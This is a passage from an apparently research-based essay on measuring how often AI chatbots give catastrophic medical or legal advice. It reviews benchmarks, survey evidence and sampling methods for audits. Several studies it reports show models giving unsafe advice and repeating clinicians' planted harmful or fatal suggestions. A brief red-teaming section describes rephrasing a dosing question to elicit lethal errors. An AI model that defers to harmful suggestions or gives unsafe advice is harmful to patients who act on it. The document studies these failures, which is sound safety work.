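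Multiplying the first two links for each kind of danger and adding up the results gives the catastrophic-error rate, p. The last two links determine how much harm follows. Most tests measure only the second link, how often a model errs once researchers have put it in a dangerous situation.

### Errors in specialist consultations

The most thorough test of the second link is NOHARM, a benchmark presented in *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). It is built from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which primary care doctors wrote to specialists for advice about patients. Physicians chose 100 cases with enough detail and clinical significance across ten specialties, and altered them to hide the patients' identities. Specialists then picked ten variations of each case that should not change the advice, such as an extra item of medical history,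 for a total of 1,000 variants.

The researchers listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in these cases, from ordering a blood test to starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 annotations. A model can err by recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. Severe harm includes shortened life expectancy and major permanent injury, so a severe error nearly meets the definition of a catastrophic error.

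In the latest version of the paper, the main analysis covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the best system's advice carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases, compared with 24.6% for the worst system. The clinical tools did best as a group. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model's advice.

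To identify omissions, a model compared each answer with the list of actions. It agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but Wu and colleagues found it very strict because it often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. An omission does its full harm only if the doctor treats the answer as a complete plan, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without prompting.

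All the models did worse on the variants than on the original cases, although the right advice was the same. The variants are useful for testing robustness, but they add less statistical evidence than their number suggests. Results for versions of the same case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85. By the formula for clustered errors, 1,100 items therefore provide about as much evidence as 115 to 185 independent ones. A model that made no severe errors on the whole benchmark could still have a true severe-error rate of about 2% on cases like these.

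The researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 American physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. They often left out the model's good recommendations. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the model's own. The study bears on the third link by showing that physicians don't simply copy what they read. This can deprive patients of good advice as well as protect them from bad.

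Wu and colleagues write that their harm rates describe the selected cases and are not rates of real clinical events. The 24.6% is therefore not an estimate of the share of AI medical advice that is dangerous.

### Ordinary questions from patients

The test that included the constipation question is closer to what the public asks. Four chatbots each answered the same 222 questions between September and December 2024, for a total of 888 answers. The questions were short, such as "How do you treat hypothermia?", and many came from common internet searches. Physicians, who did not know which chatbot had written each answer, marked an answer unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

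Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave unsafe answers to 5.0% of the questions, and GPT-4o to 13.5%. The share of answers with any problem, including poor writing or a failure to ask about the patient's history, ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Companies have since replaced all four models, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

Some of the answers were plainly dangerous. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, but that milk can transmit an infection that is often fatal in infants. The "unsafe" rating also covered a suggestion to eat 500 to 750 fewer calories a day, for which the worst outcomes listed were problems such as nutritional deficiencies and muscle loss. Only one physician rated each answer, so there is no way to tell how often a second would have disagreed.

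The paper estimates more than 2 million unsafe answers a month by applying the 5% rate to 43 million questions. That rate can't be assumed to hold for all medical questions, because the researchers deliberately chose those that seek advice about diagnosis or treatment, which carry the most risk, and left out those that only seek information. The 43 million is also the number of Americans who ask a medical question at least once a month, so the number of questions could be much higher.

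How often a model follows clinical guidelines is an even looser measure of danger. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, generated conversations around 32,155 recommendations from official guidelines. GPT-5 followed 63.2% of the recommendations, and the weakest of the eight models followed 21.8%. A departure from a guideline may be harmless, so the 37% of recommendations that GPT-5 didn't follow can't be read as the share of users it endangers.

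### Missed emergencies

Triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care, is a better place to look for catastrophic errors, because a wrong decision can send a dying patient home. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, on 60 short written cases, each in 16 versions. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, attracted wide attention in February 2026. They reported that the tool recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies.

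Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that that figure rests on four cases. Two described severe asthma and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Each case had 16 versions, and 33 of the 64 answers were not urgent enough. The versions changed details such as the patient's race and sex, so the answers cover far fewer than 64 independent emergencies.

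Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the basic version of the four cases to six newer models. With the original instructions, which forced the model to choose a letter and forbade questions, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough, all of them about one asthma case. When they rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models read the same rewritten cases but had to choose a letter.

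Every free-text answer counted as a failure recommended same-day care. The rating scale had no category for that, so the raters placed these answers under "within 24 to 48 hours". Same-day care could still be too late for someone with severe asthma, but recommending it is a very different mistake from telling the patient to wait two days. The test's format can also hide or create errors. In a separate experiment with an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

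In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) used a broader set of emergencies. They tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 112 psychiatric cases, 28 of them emergencies. The chatbots recommended too little urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5%). In all 23, they advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours and reported high confidence.

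The 95% confidence interval for that 5.5% runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. It would have been roughly 3.7% to 8.2% if the 415 trials had been independent, but they weren't, because the chatbots all faced the same 28 emergencies.

In 97% of their mistakes, the chatbots recommended more urgency than the case needed. This caution is probably the right bias, though it does harm if it fills emergency departments or teaches people to ignore the advice. The test was easier than real use in one way, because each message contained every fact the chatbot needed and was typically 564 words long. A person in a psychiatric crisis may write one sentence and may not think anything is wrong.

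### When a doctor suggests the mistake

In real use, questions often contain a wrong idea. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how models respond to a doctor's bad suggestions. They took 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and wrote plausible but mistaken next steps for each. Clinicians judged 246 of these steps harmful and graded the harm as mild, moderate, severe or fatal. The researchers then gave each case and its bad suggestions to 21 configurations of eight models, 20 times each, and told the models to analyse the case independently.

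| Harm if followed | Suggestions repeated at least once in 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Fatal | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The percentages are averages over the 21 configurations. Models repeated fatal suggestions less often than mild ones, which is reassuring, but the first column falls by less than half. That is far smaller than the hundredfold drop one might assume between mild and fatal errors.

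The two columns also differ most for the most serious suggestions. Most of the fatal suggestions that a model repeated appeared in fewer than half of its runs, so a tester who asked once could easily have missed them. Lopez and colleagues therefore run the model many times and keep only the steps that appear in most runs. This filter would remove most of the fatal suggestions, but also about a fifth of the helpful ones.

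GPT-4o repeated 21 of the 27 fatal suggestions at least once (77.8%), while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 3 (11.1%). With only 27 such suggestions, the evidence on fatal errors is limited, even though the study includes thousands of answers per model. The researchers supplied the bad suggestions themselves, so the study cannot measure how often doctors make them.

### Drug injection and poisoning

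Evidence on other dangerous subjects is sparser. Some people inject medicines made for swallowing, and a filter can remove particles that would otherwise enter the blood. In *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) scored four models on their advice about filtering and local services. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o 77%, but a small version of DeepSeek R1 scored 22% and Llama 4 scored 18%. The gap suggests that the choice of chatbot matters a lot for these users. Like other percentage scores, these do not measure how serious the mistakes were.

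*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared hospital records that models and physicians wrote for patients with acute poisoning. DeepSeek did about as well as the physicians on pesticides and biological toxins, while ChatGPT did significantly worse. These records are for hospital staff who already have the patient in front of them, so they are weak evidence about what a chatbot tells a parent whose child has just swallowed something.

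### Legal advice

Tests of legal advice mostly describe what goes wrong without measuring how often. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) reports problems that specialist lawyers found in chatbot advice on immigration, foreclosure and personal injury. The chatbots failed to ask for facts that the analysis depended on, such as whether a user who had been in a car accident had neurological injuries. They also told users what to do instead of setting out the options, and encouraged them to go ahead without a lawyer. The accident example came from small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and an early DeepSeek, so stronger ones might do better.

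*LexPilot* (2026) reports how models handled Chinese civil cases in which a layperson had left out important details. GPT-5.4 recognised that something was missing in only 7.3% of them. In another 31.7% it gave general advice that covered the different possibilities, and in 19.7% it gave general advice without mentioning the gap. In the remaining 41% or so, it went straight to predicting the verdict. Two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, recognised the gap even less often.

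Failing to ask is especially dangerous in law because so much depends on dates and places. Without the date of a ruling and which court made it, a chatbot cannot work out whether the time for an appeal has run out. There seems to be no good estimate of how often chatbots give people the wrong deadline or apply the law of the wrong jurisdiction. The *LexPilot* figures count questions that chatbots failed to ask, and many of the answers they gave without asking may still have been right.

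*PLawBench* (2026) examined 183 poor answers to members of the public and found that models often misjudged how events led to legal consequences or which evidence a claim needed. The researchers selected these answers for their low scores, so the sample shows what kinds of mistakes to expect but not how common they are.

Court cases with invented citations have the same limitation. The appeal mentioned earlier shows that a trial court can rely on invented cases, but there is no count of all the filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. Court records also over-represent errors that are easy to prove, and they omit people who never filed a valid claim because a chatbot told them it was hopeless.

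### Who acts on wrong advice

The best evidence on the third link comes from professionals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw AI answers with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these and changed it in 17.

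Nearly all of those reversals happened when the citations seemed to support the wrong answer. In those cases, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The samples are small, but the difference is large.

It would be a mistake to estimate harm by multiplying the rate of catastrophic errors by the share of users who follow advice in general. An absurd error may injure nobody because nobody believes it, while users may follow a convincing one most of the time. Raters are also most likely to miss the convincing errors.

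Patients lack the medical training to check an answer, though many check it in other ways. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* describes a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 American adults. In it, 59% of recent users said they researched with AI before seeing a doctor, but 14% said AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 42% of people who asked a chatbot about their physical health did not follow up with a professional.

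Most of those people may have been right not to seek care. Someone with a cold who skips an appointment saves time and money, but the surveys do not distinguish that person from someone who stayed at home with a heart attack. In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users also said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. These errors are probably the least likely to hurt users, because users noticed them.

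| Study | Where the situations came from | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Selected real consultations | Errors, and physicians' use of AI advice |
| *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* | Selected common questions | Unsafe answers |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Invented psychiatric cases | Missed emergencies |
| Lopez and colleagues | Published cases with planted mistakes | Repetition of harmful suggestions |
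| *LexPilot* | Lay consultations with missing facts | Failure to notice the gap |
| Chanda and colleagues | Exam-style questions | Whether physicians accept wrong answers |
| Raynes and Maese | Users' own recent experience | Skipped visits, by users' own account |

None of these studies measured how often dangerous situations arise in real use, and none followed people to see whether an answer had injured them.

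### Why the test rates do not give p

In the test, chatbots recommended too little urgency in 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies. If they did as well in real use, and one health question in 1,000 described such an emergency, these errors would make up about 1 in 18,000 answers. The rate would be about 1 in 1,800 if emergencies made up 1 in 100 questions, and about 1 in 180,000 if they made up 1 in 10,000. The test provides no evidence about which share is correct, because the researchers decided how many emergencies to include.

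Every test that uses difficult or dangerous cases measures an error rate for those cases. That rate has to be multiplied by their share of real use to show how much they add to the overall error rate. Choosing such cases is still good practice, since a test full of questions about mild colds would reveal very little.

A second reason is that an answer can have the potential for harm even if that harm rarely happens. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, makes this point about a study in which evaluators judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers correct. The study did not measure how often people were misdiagnosed or treated late. Some users also check or ignore advice, which reduces the number of injuries but not p.

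### Why they do not show that p is low

The tests also can't show that the real rate is tiny, because they include only dangers that someone thought of, and there may be very many others. Suppose there are 5,000 kinds of dangerous situation, each of which arises in one question out of 10 million. Together they would arise in one question out of 2,000. If a model made a catastrophic error on a fifth of those questions, they alone would produce a catastrophic-error rate of 1 in 10,000 across all questions. A benchmark of 100 cases could include at most 100 of the 5,000 kinds.

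Real conversations can also be harder than test cases. People leave out their other medicines, describe symptoms vaguely, or ask about the wrong problem, and tests that supply every relevant fact don't measure how well a model handles this. The product people use may differ from the tested model too. Wu and colleagues tried about a tenth of their benchmark by hand on clinical AI products, and the results were worse than through the automated connection in every case where they could compare the two. They ran the manual tests on different dates, which might explain some of the gap.

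Finally, the same people may face higher risks at more than one link. KFF found that 19% of people who used AI for health information gave the cost of care as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular doctor or could not get an appointment. These users may have left an illness untreated for longer, which makes a dangerous situation more likely, and they have fewer ways to check the answer. If so, multiplying averages for all users would underestimate the harm.

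### Doctors, lawyers or no advice

Defenders of AI advice object that these tests compare chatbots with perfection, when the fair comparison is with doctors, lawyers or no advice at all. This is a good objection, since doctors and lawyers make catastrophic errors too.

The evidence on average quality often favours AI. Many models scored higher on NOHARM than the physicians in the randomised study, though the scoring penalised short plans, and a busy doctor may write down only the main steps. In the 2025 study *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India*, evaluators scored advice to a client with a consumer complaint. GPT-4 came first, and the human expert scored below every AI model. This was a single task, and some evaluators found that GPT-4's advice lacked specific procedural details, which can matter more to a client than a clear and sympathetic tone.

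Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, compared an AI system for telephone triage with a panel of five nurses on 50 scenarios. The system chose the right level of care in 98% and the nurses in 94.4%, a difference of less than two scenarios. The system applies the same written guidelines that nurses use. On the full test set, it was right 95% of the time, while a language model without the guidelines was right only 47% of the time. The result strongly supports building guidelines into triage systems, but it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot matches a nurse.

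But these studies compare averages, and nobody has counted catastrophic errors by AI or by human advisers in a large enough sample. The physicians who tested the 888 answers say that the rate of unsafe answers from doctors is unknown. They plausibly guess that it is far below 5%, because a doctor can see the patient's record and ask questions. If the rates for AI and doctors were both near 1 in 10,000, detecting a twofold difference would take hundreds of thousands of answers from each, and few health systems could collect that many from doctors.

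NOHARM's comparison with no advice has a similar gap. Doing nothing looked worse than every model, but the patients already had a doctor, who was waiting for a specialist's reply, so their realistic alternative was that doctor's own plan. People who cannot afford a doctor are closer to choosing between a chatbot and nothing, and for them even a fairly unreliable chatbot might prevent more deaths than it causes. The 14% who skipped a visit because of what AI told them would otherwise have seen a doctor. A chatbot with the same error rate for both groups could therefore make people who cannot afford a doctor safer and people who skip a visit less safe.

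## Choosing which questions to review

A developer can concentrate on dangerous questions and still estimate the catastrophic-error rate, p, for all real use. The questions have to come from real traffic, and the developer has to know the chance of picking each one. Survey statisticians developed the main methods for doing this between the 1930s and the 1950s.

### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. A developer might put questions about drug doses, chest pain and court deadlines into a high-risk group and everything else into a low-risk group. The estimate then weights each group's error rate by its share of traffic:

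estimated p = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + …

Here Wₕ is group h's share of all answers, and p̂ₕ is the share of reviewed answers in that group that are catastrophic errors. The weights correct for reviewing risky questions more often, so the estimate is right on average however the developer divides the reviews among the groups, as long as every group gets some.

The division of reviews does affect precision. If nₕ is the number of reviews in group h and the traffic is much larger than the sample, the variance of the estimate is:

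variance = W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂ + …

Sₕ is the standard deviation within the group, which for a yes-or-no outcome is √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). In 1934 Jerzy Neyman published the allocation that minimises this variance for a fixed total of n reviews:

nₕ = n × WₕSₕ / (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …)

Neyman allocation gives more reviews to groups that are larger or whose answers vary more. When errors are rare, more variation means a higher error rate. The variance of the estimated overall error rate is (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + …)²/n, where W is each group's share of all answers, S is the standard deviation within that group, and n is the total number of reviews.

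Suppose a developer can review 10,000 answers, and p, the overall rate of catastrophic errors, is 1 in 10,000. A filter puts 1% of questions into a high-risk group, where 0.9% of answers are catastrophic errors.

| | High-risk group | Low-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 1% | 99% |
| Error rate | 1 in 111 | 1 in 99,000 |
| Share of all catastrophic errors | 90% | 10% |
| Reviews in a typical random sample | 100 | 9,900 |
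| Reviews under Neyman allocation | 2,309 | 7,691 |
| Errors expected under Neyman allocation | 20.8 | 0.08 |
| Share of the remaining variance | 23% | 77% |

A simple random sample would contain one catastrophic error on average, so the estimated error rate would have a relative standard error of about 100%. Neyman allocation reduces this to 41%, the same as reviewing six times as many randomly chosen answers. Reducing it to 10% would take about 167,000 reviews with Neyman allocation, instead of 1 million with random sampling. At ten minutes per review, a physician would still need about 28,000 hours.

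Nearly all of the gain comes from moving reviews to the high-risk group. If the developer drew exactly 100 high-risk answers and 9,900 low-risk ones, the relative standard error would still be 99.6%.

The filter does not have to give accurate probabilities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) covers a similar method for auditing AI outputs and explains that a model's badly calibrated confidence scores can still be useful if they separate outputs with different error rates. Random sampling within each group keeps the estimate valid, and a poor filter only makes it less precise.

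How much a filter helps depends mainly on the share of errors it puts into the high-risk group. If that group were still 1% of traffic, a filter that caught half of the errors would help as much as doing 1.7 times as many reviews, and one that caught 99% would help as much as doing 25 times as many.

### The errors the filter misses

The low-risk group has only a tenth of the errors but contributes more than three quarters of the remaining uncertainty. In about 92% of such audits, the 7,691 low-risk reviews will find no catastrophic error, and the estimate will typically be about 10% too low.

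That is a small mistake, but the developer can't tell it from a large one. Suppose the filter is much worse than the developer thinks, and the low-risk group contains as many catastrophic errors as the high-risk group. The true p is then 1.8 in 10,000, but there is still about an even chance that the low-risk reviews will contain no error. If they contain none, the audit's estimate will be roughly half the true rate.

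The usual formula for the margin of error does not show this, because it estimates each group's variance from the errors found there. A group with no observed errors therefore appears to contribute no uncertainty. In the original example, the reported relative standard error would be about 22% instead of 41%. The rule of three reflects the uncertainty better. After 7,691 reviews with no errors found, the low-risk group alone could still add 3.9 catastrophic errors per 10,000 answers to the total, nearly four times the true rate.

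Stratification therefore helps much more with estimating p than with proving that it is low. A random sample of 10,000 answers with no catastrophic errors would give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is slightly lower than the bound on the low-risk group alone.

Neyman allocation has a related weakness, because it requires the error rates that the developer is trying to find. Moderately wrong guesses at these rates make the estimate only slightly less precise. If the developer believed the filter caught 99% of errors when it really caught 90%, half the reviews would go to each group, and the relative standard error would be 46% instead of 41%.

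A pilot sample of 1,000 low-risk answers would find no errors 99% of the time. A developer who then put the resulting standard deviation of zero into the allocation formula would send no further reviews to that group. *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation* (2025), on checking medical records, warns that these estimates are volatile when samples are small and that a group's allocation can fall to zero. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum number of reviews for each group. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead draws plausible values for each group's variance at random and uses them to allocate reviews, so groups whose variance is still uncertain continue to get some.

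Dividing the low-risk group further is a more useful remedy. If a second filter finds a middle group with 9% of traffic and 9% of the errors, the remaining 90% of traffic contains 1% of the errors. Neyman allocation would give each of the three groups about a third of the reviews, and the relative standard error would fall to 28%. The 10,000 reviews would then give an estimate as precise as almost 130,000 random ones.

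### What real health conversations suggest about risk groups

Some kinds of health question appear to be much riskier than others. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 health conversations. A model rater rated 33–48% of the conversations about symptoms and medical conditions as high-risk, but only 8–12% of those asking for general health information. These ratings cover problems much milder than catastrophic errors, and people checked only the flagged conversations, so their check provides no evidence about what the model rater missed.

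A fourfold difference in error rates helps sampling only a little. If catastrophic errors were four times as common in a third of the traffic as in the rest, Neyman allocation would improve the estimate only about as much as reviewing 12% more answers. The filter in the worked example splits the traffic into two groups, with errors almost 900 times as common in one as in the other. To get close to that, a developer would probably need to filter on the answer as well as the topic, and look for specific dangers such as a daily dose for a drug meant to be taken weekly.

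The study also shows how a filter can put dangerous questions in the low-risk group. When the model rater received facts from the user's earlier conversations, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe looked unsafe for that user. Fitness questions had been among the safest, but became some of the riskiest once the rater had information about the users' medical conditions. A filter that uses only the current question would miss many of these.

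### Inverse-probability weights

A developer can also give every answer its own chance of review. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952, counts each error in the sample as 1/π errors, where π is the probability that the sample would include that answer:

estimated p = (1/N) × sum of 1/πᵢ over the errors found

If a reviewed answer is a catastrophic error and had a 1 in 50 chance of review, it counts as 50 errors, because about 49 similar answers probably went unreviewed. Every answer must have some chance of review, because weighting can't correct for answers that could never be sampled.

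Stratified sampling is a special case in which all the answers in a group have the same chance of being reviewed. Suppose the 10,000 reviews in the example come from 10 million answers, which contain 1,000 catastrophic errors. Each error found in the high-risk group counts for about 43, so the expected 20.8 errors add up to about 900, the correct number for that group. Each error found in the low-risk group counts for 1,287. If the reviewers find one, the estimate jumps from about 900 to almost 2,200, more than twice the true total.

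The method can produce such a jump even when it works correctly. Most audits of this kind come out slightly low and a few come out far too high, so the average is right. But a developer who runs only one audit may be tempted to dismiss an occasional error on a low-risk question as a fluke. If developers leave out those errors, their estimates will be too low on average.

The weights magnify reviewers' mistakes in the same way. If a reviewer wrongly called 1 in 1,000 harmless low-risk answers catastrophic, the sample would contain about eight false alarms, and the estimate would rise by nearly 10,000. It therefore makes sense to have several specialists check any error found in a rarely sampled group before it enters the calculation.

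### How online platforms measure rare violations

Social media companies have used these methods for years to measure prevalence, usually the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. In *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020), Facebook reported that 10 to 11 of every 10,000 views included hate speech, based on a labelled sample of what people saw.

YouTube uses stratified sampling to choose which views to review. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how a machine-learning model scores videos for risk and YouTube divides views into four risk groups, plus a fifth for videos without a score. Trained people review thousands of sampled views a day, and YouTube adjusts how it divides the sample among the groups daily, using each group's violation rate over the previous 90 days. In early 2021, the estimated overall violation rate was 0.18%,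 with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points.

Barnett tested the method on a hypothetical population with a violation rate of 0.2%. With 4,000 reviews, the standard error was 0.054 percentage points, compared with about 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would have needed about 1.7 times as many reviews to be as precise. The gain was much smaller than in the chatbot example because the riskiest 1% of views contained only a quarter of the violations. Google paid for the assessment, and Barnett did not examine the scoring model or the quality of the human reviews.

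*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest selects content to label. An item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its number of views times a risk score, with a small constant added to the score so that every item has some chance. A language model labels the sampled items, and Pinterest divides each label by the item's selection probability to correct for the uneven sampling. In three policy areas, samples drawn using the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

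Sampling can favor high scores too heavily. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, using the risk score made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Squaring the score narrowed it by about a further 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as the plain score did. This happened because low-scoring violations became so unlikely to be sampled that any that were sampled carried a very large weight.

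When the researchers made the risk score worse at recognising violations, the intervals widened by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed almost unbiased. That is useful to a chatbot developer, whose filter will also become outdated as users and models change.

False alarms by the labelling model are Pinterest's main problem, as they are when models rate AI answers. When an estimate rises suspiciously, the company relabels the sample and sends the violations that most influence the estimate to human experts.

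The platforms show that companies can run this kind of measurement every day. But the published violation rates are at least ten times the illustrative rate for catastrophic errors. Most violations are also easier to judge than an answer about methotrexate and trimethoprim, and video reviewers cost much less than rheumatologists.

### Two-phase review

In a two-phase design, a cheap rater, usually a model, first screens a very large number of answers. Experts then review a random part of both the flagged and the unflagged answers. The estimate is the same as in stratified sampling, with the flags defining the groups:

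estimated p = share flagged × error rate among flagged + share unflagged × error rate among unflagged

The model rater from the earlier section had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. With 10,000 expert reviews, Neyman allocation would assign about 1,700 to flagged answers and 8,300 to unflagged ones. The relative standard error would be 53%, and reviewing answers at random would take 3.5 times as many reviews to match it. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method does not require the rater's sensitivity or specificity, because experts measure the errors in both groups directly.

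The closest real example comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. It counted a conversation as a failure if the user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and neither the chatbot nor a separate safety system provided crisis resources.

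A model rater read each conversation four times. In the first 10,000, it flagged 576 at least once. The safety system had already caught 300 of these, and psychologists reviewed the other 276. They confirmed 45 cases of risk, and in 42 of them the chatbot itself had given crisis resources. The other three were failures. This threshold had produced more work than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers raised it to three flags out of four for the second 10,000. They found no failures in that set. In total, they found three failures in 20,000 conversations, or 0.015%.

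Clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations without seeing the model's ratings. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 conversations puts the failure rate below 0.5%, a limit about 33 times the 0.015% found by screening all 20,000. If the clinicians had found one failure that the model had not flagged, it would have represented about 33 failures among the 20,000 and raised the estimated total from 3 to about 36.

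Stamatis and colleagues also adjust the count for the model rater's sensitivity. The rater flagged all six confirmed cases in the random sample, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%, which would imply about 5.5 failures instead of three. Even this range may be too narrow, because the chatbot handled all six cases correctly. They therefore provide no direct evidence of how well the rater detects cases the chatbot gets wrong, and both could easily miss a disguised or ambiguous message.

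These results are careful by the standards of the field, and the researchers acknowledge that the random sample could miss rare kinds of failure. The results also show that there is much less evidence about conversations that weren't flagged.

Anthropic has screened far more conversations, but for a different kind of harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had one Claude model remove irrelevant conversations from a set of 1.5 million and a stronger one classify the rest. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, in 0.076% of conversations. The screening model kept almost 90% of the relevant moderate and severe cases in validation, so some were lost, which lowers the figure. False alarms by the second model raise it. If that model wrongly rated just 0.076% of harmless conversations as severe, those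 errors alone could account for the whole figure.

Privacy partly explains why Sharma and colleagues relied on models. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) points out that human review may be undesirable or impossible when it exposes users' conversations to strangers, and suggests checking a classifier on synthetic and outside data instead. It also warns that the classifier's probabilities may not carry over to real traffic. Two-phase review makes the privacy problem worse, because the experts mostly read conversations that nobody had reason to suspect. A company can ask for volunteers, as Slingshot AI did, but the estimate then applies only to people like those who agree.

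### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, the method mentioned earlier, keeps a simple random sample and uses the model's flags only to adjust the result:

estimated p = Y + λ × (F_all − F_sample)

Y is the error rate the experts found, F_all is the model's flag rate on all answers, and F_sample is its flag rate on the answers the experts labelled. If the experts' sample contains unusually many flagged answers, it probably also contains unusually many errors, so the formula lowers the estimate. The original version sets λ to 1, while the tuned version sets it to the value that minimises the variance.

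*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule for the tuned version. When the model has rated far more answers than the experts, the share of expert labels saved is about R², the squared correlation between the model's flags and the experts' labels. For example, an R² of 0.5 cuts the number of expert labels needed by about half.

R² depends on both the rater and how common errors are. The table uses the same model rater throughout and assumes that model ratings are free and unlimited.

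| Share of answers with an error | Labels saved by tuned prediction-powered inference | Labels saved by two-phase review with Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 35% | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 71% |

The two methods are about equally good when errors are common. As errors become rarer, false alarms weaken the correlation, but two-phase review keeps its advantage because it changes which answers the experts read.

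This limitation comes from the random sample, not from adjusting for predictions. The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), included cases in which ordinary inference did better because the model was too inaccurate or had rated too few examples. Later methods combine the adjustment with unequal sampling. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested several designs on online comments that humans had already labelled in full, so the researchers knew the right answers. Under uniform sampling, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time in 47 of the combinations tested. That number was 12 under a stratified two-phase design and 9 under active inference, which picks comments according to how uncertain the model's prediction is and how much each comment matters to the estimate.

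### Red teaming

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Its goal is different from estimation, so the best use of reviews is also different. With 10,000 reviews in the worked example, a red team that looked only at high-risk questions would find about 90 catastrophic errors, while Neyman allocation would find about 21. A developer who wants errors to fix should prefer the red team's approach, but the 90 errors would provide no evidence about the low-risk group.

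Red teams also usually write their own questions. Suppose a tester tries 200 ways of asking about methotrexate, and the model recommends a daily dose in ten of them. This proves that the model can make a lethal error, which is reason enough to fix it. But the 5% failure rate depends on the tester's wording and persistence, and like the benchmark rates, it doesn't measure how often patients ask such questions. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) likewise distinguishes its aim of finding prompts with hidden failures from that of active testing, which also favors some examples over others but does so to estimate performance.

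OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a test on more than 1,000 mental health conversations, chosen because they were likely to produce bad responses. An updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of them, compared with 27% for the earlier version. The company says that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic.

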